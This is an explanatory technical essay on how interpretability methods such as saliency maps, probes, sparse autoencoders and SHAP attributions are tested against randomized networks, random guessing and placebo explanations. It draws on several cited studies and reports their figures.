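Even after full randomization, one measure can show almost no change while another shows a complete change. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, July 2026) reports an example. The model is a small classifier for medical images that produces its own explanations. It divides an image into 196 patches and calculates how much evidence each one provides for a class. The saliency map is this evidence converted into positive numbers that add up to 1.

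Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the maps before and after for 28 images, four from each of seven datasets. He also tested other explainers, including two versions of attention rollout, which traces how attention passes information between patches across layers. The top-10% overlap is the share of the highest-ranked tenth of patches that the two maps have in common, which would be 0.10 by chance.

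| Explainer | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH-ViT's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

qZACH-ViT's own map hardly changed as measured by cosine similarity, but the top 10% of the two maps overlapped no more than random rankings would. The average overlap was 0.109, which is consistent with chance because the average for random rankings over 28 images would typically be within about 0.01 of the chance level.

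The high cosine similarity arises because all the attributions are positive and similar in size. Take two maps of four patches, with attributions of 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8 in one and 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8 in the other. Their correlation is zero, but their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1.44 + 0.96 + 0.96 + 0.64}{4.16} \approx 0.96$$

Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average first, so the shared average of 1 dominates the result. More generally, two unrelated maps with the same average $m$ and standard deviation $s$ have a cosine similarity of about $1/(1 + s^2/m^2)$, which gets closer to 1 as the maps get smoother. Kokhlikyan and colleagues didn't have this problem with text because their attributions included both positive and negative values.

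The choice of measure also changes which explainer looks most sensitive. Integrated Gradients has the lowest cosine similarity in the table, but its overlap and rank correlation are the second highest, after attention rollout. More than a fifth of its top patches stayed the same, about twice as many as expected by chance. Angelakis describes it as the most clearly sensitive to the weights on every measure, but the overlap and rank correlation don't support this.

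Low overlap is also ambiguous, because noisy maps produce it too. RISE has the lowest overlap in the table, but this may be because its maps were mostly noise even before randomization. On the trained network, its attributions had a correlation of only 0.011 with the effect of covering each patch, compared with 0.001 for random attributions. The rank correlation of −0.163 for qZACH-ViT's own map is puzzling because correlations between unrelated maps should average close to zero. Some structure may have survived with its order partly reversed.

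### Drawing conclusions from a result

The table applies only if the evaluator has compared each similarity score with the score that unrelated maps would get, which is about zero for rank correlation but can be close to 1 for cosine similarity.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation changes, and repeated runs on the trained network agree | It depends on the weights | Whether it marks the features that matter |
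| The explanation changes, but repeated runs on the trained network disagree just as much | None, because noise alone could cause the change | Whether averaging many runs would reveal a dependence on the weights |
| It stays similar when only the top layers are random | It depends little on those layers | Whether it should have changed more, given the trained lower layers and any skip connections |
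| It stays similar when every weight is random | For this network and these images, it mostly reflects the input or the architecture | Whether the same would happen on another task |
| Absolute values stay similar, but signed values don't | The signs depend on the weights, so a map without signs hides the change | Whether the signed attributions are accurate |
| Cosine similarity stays high, but top-10% overlap falls to chance | The highest-ranked features changed | Whether the change reflects the model or noise |
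| Two explainers pass, and one has a lower similarity score | Both explanations changed | Which explainer is better |

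## Measuring significance against randomized networks

Scoring a random explainer on the trained model shows whether a real explainer beats guessing. Another reference point is the real explainer's score on randomized networks, where there is nothing learned to explain. That score must come from the architecture, the input or the explainer itself. This approach compares the maps' scores before and after randomization, whereas the parameter randomization test compares the maps themselves.

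*A Random CNN Sees Objects* (Cao and Wu, 2021) shows how much the choice of reference point can matter. The paper studies SCDA, which is closely related to saliency methods. SCDA locates objects by adding up the activations in a network's last convolutional layer and marking every position above the average. Cao and Wu drew a box from the marked area and counted it as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 50%. The table compares a trained ResNet-50 with randomly initialized ones, averaged over three runs.

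| | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | Birds, trained | Birds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCDA | 51.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% | 41.8% |
| CAM | 52.9% | 33.8% | 50.0% | 26.0% |

Training adds less than four points to SCDA's accuracy, but 19 and 24 points to CAM's, because CAM also uses the weights that connect the activations to each class. Someone who saw only the two ImageNet scores for trained networks would think the methods were about equally good at revealing what a network had learned. Cao and Wu suspect that random networks find objects because backgrounds have less texture, so ReLUs are more likely to output zero there. When they replaced the ReLUs with sigmoids, the random networks' accuracy on birds fell to 22.6%.

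In a deletion test in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), DeepLIFT maps from a completely randomized ResNet-34 did slightly better than random noise but much worse than maps from the trained network. Most of DeepLIFT's advantage over noise therefore comes from training, and a little comes from the architecture and the image.

### The Monte Carlo test

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) turn this comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that a convincing explanation of a random network is the same kind of false discovery.

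The test has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how well an explanation fits the network. For attributions, this could be their correlation with intervention effects, meaning the measured changes in the output when someone alters each feature.
2. Compute the statistic for the trained network.
3. Create $B$ randomized networks, run the same explainer on each, and compute the statistic again.
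4. Count the randomized networks that score at least as high as the trained one. If there are $k$ of them, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

The formula treats the trained network as one of $B+1$ networks. If the trained network were no different from the others, each would have probability $1/(B+1)$ of scoring highest.

Suppose a lender has a neural network with ten features. For each of 200 applicants, an explainer produces ten attributions, and the lender replaces each feature with its average value to see how much the output changes. The correlation between attributions and changes, averaged over applicants, is 0.72. The lender then repeats the procedure on 20 randomized networks and gets correlations between 0.41 and 0.66, averaging 0.55. None of them reaches 0.72, so $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$, the lowest value possible with 20 networks. If one had been 0.74, the p-value would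 be $2/21 \approx 0.095$.

The explainer typically reaches a correlation of 0.55 on networks that have learned nothing about lending. Its 0.72 is a much smaller improvement over that baseline than over zero, the expected correlation for attributions drawn at random.

Méloux and colleagues point out that the test keeps its false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number $B$ of randomized networks. However, a small $B$ makes real differences easy to miss. Suppose a randomized network has a 3% chance of matching the trained network's score. With $B = 20$, a single match pushes the p-value above 0.05, so the test gives a significant result only 54% of the time. With $B = 100$, the result stays significant with up to four matches, which happens 82% of the time.

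Méloux and colleagues also write that after full randomization, "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". This is too strong, because a test at the 5% level can still let through up to one in twenty such artifacts.

A perfect explainer can also fail this test. In a linear model, gradient times input exactly matches the effect of setting each feature to zero, whatever the weights are. The correlation between attributions and effects is therefore 1 for the trained network and all 20 randomized ones, so they tie and $p = 21/21 = 1$. This high p-value means only that training didn't improve the fit between the explanation and the network.

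An evaluator could instead score each randomized network's attributions against the intervention effects measured in the trained network. In the linear example, random weights would give much lower correlations, and the trained network would rank first. The null hypothesis is then that the attributions do not depend on which network the explainer received. This is closer to the parameter randomization test, but the score also measures whether the attributions are accurate.

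### What the test found for probes

The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* test probes, not saliency maps. A probe is a simple model, often linear, trained to predict a property of the input from a network's internal activations. Researchers often take a probe's success as a sign that the network represents that property. Méloux and colleagues used 100 randomized networks in each of three experiments.

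Probes used BERT's activations, averaged over each text, to predict whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than random guessing, but none did significantly better at the 5% level than probes on the randomized networks. This means that at each layer, at least five of the 100 randomized networks matched or beat the trained BERT.

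BERT may still have learned a lot about sentiment. A randomized network gives each word its own vector, so the average vector for a review depends on which words the review contains. The probe can then learn from the labels that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. BERT's advantage over the randomized networks also grew in the later layers. Each probe had only 1,000 texts for both training and testing, so sampling error may have hidden a real difference.

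The second experiment used 500 sentences, and the probes had to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the randomized networks. Méloux and colleagues caution that the other layers also contain this information. Much of it is already available from the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input, and remains after the embeddings pass through random layers.

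BERT has 12 layers, so Holm's correction for multiple tests would require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. With 100 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer could pass. Correcting for 12 tests requires at least 239 randomized networks.

In the third experiment, probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, meaning that a linear function of them accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network.

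That figure reflects the small variation among the randomized networks more than the improvement from the trained layers. If the randomized networks' $R^2$ had a standard deviation of 0.002, a lead of 0.05 would produce it. Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement as slight and note that the embeddings already contained much of the spatial information. Someone who compared the final layer only with guessing would have credited the whole network with knowledge that is largely in the embeddings.

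### Sparse autoencoders in random transformers

A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for concepts inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of many learned features, with only a few active at a time. To check whether a feature is interpretable, researchers have a language model describe the text that activates it, then measure how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

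Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized versions of them (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). The interpretability scores for the trained and randomized models were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. The scores fell to around chance when the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding.

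In randomized models, features tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, which is easy to describe. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words. Sparse autoencoders may therefore find something extra in trained models, and Heap and colleagues claim only that the average interpretability score doesn't show it.

Studies from 2026 suggest that other measures can tell trained and randomized networks apart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high interpretability scores on a randomized GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used another way of finding features and obtained scores of 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 on randomized ones. The gap was consistent across the models,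 but with only one randomized network per model, the Monte Carlo test could not give a p-value below 0.5.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and instead made the autoencoder partly random. For example, they fixed the directions that represent its features at random values and trained only the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Because the trained parts still learned from the model's activations, the result shows that the metrics barely reward learning the feature directions, not that random guessing would score as well.

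### Choosing what to randomize

The meaning of a significant result depends on what the evaluator randomizes to create the null. Méloux and colleagues list several options and recommend that evaluators report which one they used.

| What the evaluator randomizes | What stays the same | What a significant result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed to the score |
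| All weights except the embeddings | The learned embeddings as well | The trained layers above the embeddings contributed |
| One block of layers | The rest of the trained network | Training that block contributed |
| The labels a probe learns from | The network and its activations | The activations are related to the labels |
| The orientation of the activations | Their lengths and the angles between them | The result depends on particular units or directions |

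The size of the random weights matters too. Heap and colleagues tested networks with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and also networks with their original weights from before training. On several measures, the networks with matched mean and variance were closer to the trained network. A difference between a trained network and a newly initialized one may therefore partly reflect the size of the weights rather than what they encode.

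Shuffling a probe's labels takes little compute, but the test is often easy to pass. Any layer whose probe clearly beats guessing would normally pass it, including all the BERT layers in the IMDb experiment. The label randomization test for attributions takes more compute, since $B = 20$ would mean 20 training runs, while randomizing weights needs no training.

Rotating the activations is useless for testing a linear probe. If $R$ is a rotation, $w$ is the probe's weights and $h$ is an activation vector, then

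$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w \cdot h$$

Rotating the activations doesn't change an ordinary linear probe's score, because rotating the probe's weights to match undoes the effect. But rotation mixes all the units together, so it is a good check on a claim that one particular unit represents a concept.

*PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) gives an example of a null that is too weak. The paper studies networks trained to solve equations from physics and looks for quantities from those equations in the activations. One test shuffled each quantity's values across points in space and time. Every quantity passed by more than five standard deviations, because shuffling destroys smoothness, and even an untrained network's activations vary smoothly.

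They therefore compared each network with five untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, a linear probe recovered the diffusion term with an $R^2$ of 0.66, while 95% of the comparison networks scored below 0.08. Including networks trained on other equations makes this stronger evidence than a comparison with untrained networks alone, because it helps rule out that training on any equation would have produced the same result.

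Patil and colleagues count a result as beating the null if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the comparison scores. With only 20 comparison networks, a score can pass this cutoff even if one of those networks scores higher. The Monte Carlo formula would then give a p-value of 0.095.

Shuffling labels is sometimes the stricter test. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether a direction in a language model's activations carries a cue about which answer to choose. It compared that direction with two nulls. The first was a random direction with the same statistical spread as the activations, and the second repeated the whole fitting procedure with shuffled answer labels. The second was stricter because, unlike a random direction, a direction fitted to shuffled labels still benefits from any bias in the fitting procedure.

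A null can also be too strict to be useful. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that in some language models, a few dimensions have such large activations that random directions drawn to match the activations nearly all point the same way. In a Qwen model, the 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between such directions was 0.995. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so even a real relationship could barely exceed that threshold. The paper proposes rescaling each dimension by its standard deviation before drawing the directions.

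### Several explanations can fit equally well

A significant result doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one binary input $X$ and two internal units, $A$ and $B$, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. The loan model that refuses an applicant for high debt or for many recent applications has the same structure.

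If an explanation lists the units that produce the output, an evaluator can check it by setting all the other units to 0. The table shows how often the network then gives the wrong output for each explanation.

| Units named | Output with the others set to 0 | Share of inputs with the wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always 0 | The share of inputs equal to 1 |
| $A$ | Equal to $X$ | 0 |
| $B$ | Equal to $X$ | 0 |
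| $A$ and $B$ | Equal to $X$ | 0 |

Three explanations fit perfectly, so they have the same score and would have the same p-value against any given set of null scores. More data or more randomized networks would not distinguish them.

Preferring the shortest explanation eliminates the third but leaves $A$ and $B$ tied. Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. An explainer that returns only $A$ gives one of two equally good answers, and a reader might wrongly expect disabling $A$ to change the output.

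Further interventions can distinguish between the explanations in this case. If the evaluator sets $A$ to 1, the real network always outputs 1. The explanation that names only $B$ treats $A$ as irrelevant, so it predicts that the output will still equal $X$, which is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation that names only $A$ in the same way. Only the explanation that names both units predicts every result correctly.

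Adding interventions can rule out explanations that fit exactly, but it can't create new ones. It is hard to know which interventions to try in a large network, which may have many backup pathways that matter only for certain inputs. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the remaining explanations until an evaluator finds interventions that separate them. In this example, that means reporting that either unit is sufficient.

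## Comparing explainers with random guessing on practical tasks

An explainer can beat chance on a benchmark and still not help anyone answer a question about the model. In the loan example, an explainer that always names debt and recent applications gets a perfect score. But a refused applicant may want to know whether paying off a tenth of her debt would lower her predicted risk, and she can't learn that from the names of two features.

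To test an explainer on a practical task, an evaluator has to define the question precisely and work out how well guessing would do. The applicant's question has a yes-or-no answer, so a coin toss is right half the time. But if the answer is yes for 80% of applicants, always saying yes is right 80% of the time, and the explainer has to beat that. The evaluator should also consider the direct alternative of lowering the debt figure by a tenth and running the model again, which takes one extra run and gives the exact answer.

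### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many questions of this kind, reading an attribution from SHAP or Integrated Gradients comes with no guarantee of doing better than guessing. The proof uses two properties that both explainers have. The first is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline:

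$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, and $X$ is drawn from the baseline data. With a single baseline input $x'$, the last term is $f(x')$.

The second property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. For such a model, the two properties together determine every attribution:

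$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

This compares the function's value at the input with its average value over the baseline. It doesn't depend on whether the function is rising or falling at the input.

Suppose a feature has the value 4, its baseline is 0, and a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases from 3 to 5. The table shows three possible functions, each linear between the listed points.

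| Feature value | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Attribution at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Model C | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but A rises between 3 and 5 while B falls. They also have the same output at 4, so knowing the prediction doesn't help tell them apart. Models A and C are identical between 3 and 5 but have attributions of opposite sign. If C's output at 0 were 2 instead of 5, its attribution would be zero, even though its output changes with the feature.

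No rule for reading the attribution can avoid this. Let $q$ be the probability that a rule answers "falls" when the attribution is 2. The rule is right about model A with probability $1-q$ and about model B with probability $q$, and these add up to 1. A coin toss is right about each model with probability ½, and always answering "rises" is right about A and wrong about B.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of specificity and sensitivity. In this example, specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right about any model that rises, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right about any model that falls. Since A and B are among those models,

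$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

and random guessing already reaches 1.

The argument requires a class of models flexible enough to include functions like A and B. For any behaviour the user asks about, the class must include models that behave that way near the input and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this. The baseline must also include some values outside the range the user asks about. Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution, so the result also covers other questions, such as whether the model responds to a watermark at all.

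### What the theorems leave open

The theorems are about the worst case. They show that completeness and linearity can't guarantee that SHAP does well, but not that it does badly on the networks that training usually produces.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for some simple polynomials. One example is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with baseline data in which $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages ½. The attribution is $(a-1) - a/2 = a/2 - 1$, which is positive when $a > 2$. The slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a > ½$. The signs therefore disagree when $a$ is between ½ and 2, which happens 28.6% of the time if $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

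Predicting the direction from the sign of the attribution would be right 71.4% of the time. Always answering "falls" does almost as well, because the slope is negative for 69.1% of these functions.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. Their attribution is $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, so anyone who knows the input and the baseline can recover the weight by dividing by $x_j - x'_j$, provided it isn't zero. The theorem also covers only rules that use the attributions for a single input. In the table's example, the attributions at 3 and 5 would be 1 and 3 for model A, and 3 and 1 for model B. Using both attributions would therefore distinguish the two models, but so would using the model's outputs at those two points, which doesn't require an explainer.

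The theorem also doesn't cover explainers that lack completeness or linearity. The gradient at 4 is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so it gives the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to a small enough change in a feature. How small the change must be depends on the model, since a function can be flat at one point and steep just beyond it. They expect a similar impossibility result for a version of SHAP that fills in absent features with values that fit the known ones, but they haven't proved it.

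### Results on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 test examples from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the model's output at 20 values of that feature.

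They asked two questions about each feature. The first was whether raising it gives a higher average output than lowering it, which matters to someone seeking a better decision. They answered this using the signed attribution. The second was whether varying the feature changes the output by an unusually large amount, meaning more than in 80% of comparable cases. They answered this using the attribution's absolute value.

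Always answering no to the second question would be right about 80% of the time, so accuracy would be misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues instead plotted the rate of correct yes answers against the rate of false alarms at 40 cut-offs. With guessing, the two rates are equal on average, however common each answer is.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to this guessing line in almost all the experiments. Integrated Gradients did somewhat better when the baseline was each feature's minimum rather than zero, but it often stayed near the line with both. On some tabular datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing. On images, every explainer was close to the line.

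The simpler methods' success on tables fits the theory, since both questions are about behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were also simpler, which would make a gradient informative over a wider range. The image result is harder to generalize because it comes from ten randomly chosen pixels per image, and changing one pixel usually has little effect on a network's output. An explainer could fail on single pixels and still identify an important region.

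### Asking the model directly

The correct answers in these experiments came from running the model. Checking ten features at 20 values each takes 200 runs. The SHAP estimates for the tables averaged over 100 baseline rows and 500 subsets of features, which can take 50,000 runs per example. So on the first question, SHAP could take far more runs than checking the model directly and give answers little better than guesses.

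Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a guarantee for direct queries. Suppose the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. To find out whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ as the feature rises by up to $\delta$, run the model at $n$ random values in that range and answer yes if any output differs from the original. If the feature has no effect, this is always right. If it has an effect of at least $\varepsilon$, the formula for the chance of detecting it is

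$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five queries find it 92% of the time. (If the output changes only at the far end of the range, each query has a 20% chance, and it takes 11 queries to pass 90%.)

The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the chance per query falls to about $0.4^{10}$, or 0.0001, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. Testing the pixels separately would take about 50 runs but would miss an effect that appears only when several change at once.

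### Correlated features and retraining

Querying one model answers questions about that model. Some users want to know instead which features matter to any model trained on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a paper from May 2026, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if one feature has a higher attribution than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
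- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness property in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

The proof uses the fact that income and debt-to-income ratio carry some of the same information. One training run might therefore produce a model that relies more on income, and another a model that relies more on the ratio. A stable ranking must order the two features the same way for both models, and a complete ranking must put one of them first, so a ranking that is both stable and complete is wrong for one of the models.

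The theorem assumes that training can produce both kinds of model. Caraker and colleagues argue that this is nearly unavoidable when two features are interchangeable and training involves chance. The order of the two features would then differ between two training runs half the time. Feature rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

The 2026 result differs from Bilodeau and colleagues' result, which concerns what someone can learn about a single fixed model. In the 2026 result, the attributions for each model may be perfectly accurate and useful, and the conflict appears only when one ranking must apply to several models. The 2026 paper wrongly describes the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

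Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of many retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. That makes sense for a researcher studying the data, but less so for a refused applicant, who needs to know why the model that refused her did so. Caraker and colleagues warn that the reasons in a refusal notice could change with the random seed used in training, but a new seed also produces a new model, which may rely on different features.

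### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

A direct query works only if the user knows what to ask. For example, a developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital's tag can add or remove the tag and compare the outputs. Explanations might be more useful when nobody suspects that the model relies on the tag.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The researchers trained networks on images in which a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background marked one class. A network counted as relying on this signal if adding it to images of other classes switched the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time. A network counted as normal only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

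The table shows the similarity, measured by SSIM, between the saliency maps for tagged images and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For the normal networks, a high score is a false alarm.

| Explainer | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
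| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backpropagation is the best at highlighting a tag that the network uses, but it also highlights the tag strongly when the network doesn't use it. For dogs, the gradient maps of the normal network are closer to the ideal map than those of the network that relies on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network used it. None of the explainers reliably showed that a network relied on the blur.

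A developer who doesn't know about the tag may see only images without it. On such hand X-rays, the maps of the two networks had an SSIM of 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem. The lower values are ambiguous, however, because they class 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. Comparing two normal networks would show how much of the difference comes from ordinary variation in training.

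Two hundred people also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Only one of two groups knew about the possible spurious signals. Some people saw no explanation, and the rest saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept named by the user affects a class.

For classifiers that relied on a spurious signal, the median rating in the uninformed group was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. Since 3 is the midpoint of the scale, participants who saw an explanation were less enthusiastic about the model but didn't reject it. In the informed group, the median was below 3 only among participants who saw TCAV scores, where it was 2.

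The uninformed group may have gotten a weak warning from SmoothGrad, since their median rating for normal classifiers stayed at 4. But the control group saw no explanation, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the content of the maps. A group shown random maps would have helped measure this.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticized the similarity measures for a related reason. In their simulation, random maps scored 0.965 for resemblance to the ideal map, where a perfect explainer scored 1. (This probably depends on how they scaled the maps, because Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM close to zero between images of random noise.)

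Their alternative is to train a second network to tell from a saliency map whether the model it explains relies on a spurious signal. Guessing is right half the time. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and held back 30 of each for testing. In the simulation, the second network was right 51.2% of the time with random maps and 82.3% with ideal ones. With real Integrated Gradients maps for images of simple computer-drawn shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98.7% on another.

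The second network often succeeded even on images from unrelated classes that didn't contain the signal, where people could see nothing unusual. The maps therefore contain information that people miss. But the network was trained on maps from 140 models labeled good or bad, all tested for the same signal. A developer who has only one model and doesn't suspect a problem wouldn't have such labeled examples.

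### People given random explanations

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave some participants random attributions as a placebo, because comparing explanations only with no explanation can't separate the value of their content from the effect of having something to look at. They recruited 796 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person made ten comparisons between two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings, and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world.

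One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. People saw a bar chart of each model's most important features. The importances came from SHAP, from one of two simple linear models (ridge and lasso), or from a random draw.

The dense version of the data had 19 numerical features. The sparse version added eight more, six of which recorded categories as zeros and ones. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

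| Data | Random | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 49.5% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Sparse | 60.2% | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Overall | 54.8% | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% |

Random explanations contain no information about the models, so people relying on them alone should score about 50%. The 60.2% on sparse data is unlikely to be luck, since each of the eight groups had about 100 people and gave about 1,000 answers. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people who had no other useful information picked the model with the lower displayed error, although they had been told not to rely on it. That shortcut gives the right answer in five of the ten dense comparisons and six of the ten sparse ones, which would produce scores of 50% and 60%. They describe this explanation as speculation that needs its own experiment, but the scores it predicts are very close to the observed ones.

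On sparse data, SHAP's score of 69.5% is 0.39 after correcting for 50% chance, but only 0.23 if the random placebo group's score is used as the baseline instead. On dense data, SHAP scored about three points higher than the placebo. Ridge explanations scored 13.5 points lower than the placebo on sparse data, perhaps because they drew people away from a shortcut that happened to work. All these results rest on the same few comparisons, and Dinu and colleagues found that some were much harder than others, so a different set might have changed the ranking of the methods.

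*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a clearer success. Its 1,150 participants studied images and a classifier's answers, then tried to predict the classifier's answers on new images. Most groups also saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test. A control group got maps that mark visually striking areas without using the classifier. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over three sessions.

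| Maps shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The husky classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass instead of the animal. Grad-CAM maps raised accuracy by 24 points over the uninformative maps, which is strong evidence that their content helped. On leaves, which are hard for non-experts to classify, all four explainers beat the control by six to eight points. On ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified, none of the explainers was meaningfully better than no maps.

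A coarse map may be enough to show people that a classifier relies on snow, but not why it confuses two similar objects in the same place. Colin and colleagues also found that standard removal-test scores didn't predict which explainers would help.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which retells the experiment, concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The table only partly supports this, because the uninformative maps lowered accuracy by three to four points on two tasks but raised it slightly on the third. The maps are nevertheless a more demanding control than random noise, since they look like plausible explanations. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) applies a similar standard in tests without human participants, counting a heatmap as working only if it beats the best of random noise, a centred blob and an edge map.

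Placebos have also been useful in studies of written explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught people chess tactics using recommended moves. One group read placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", while another read what the move achieved, such as attacking two pieces at once. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but the informative explanations led to better scores on later puzzles. Because people wrote these explanations, the result shows that good explanations can help but doesn't show that explainers produce them.

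In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models turn SHAP values for household energy forecasts into prose. In the placebo experiment, the judges were 45.0% accurate with no text, 47.9% with the real explanation and 45.8% with the placebo. The text raised their confidence whether or not it was informative. Because the judges were also language models, the study can't establish how people would respond.

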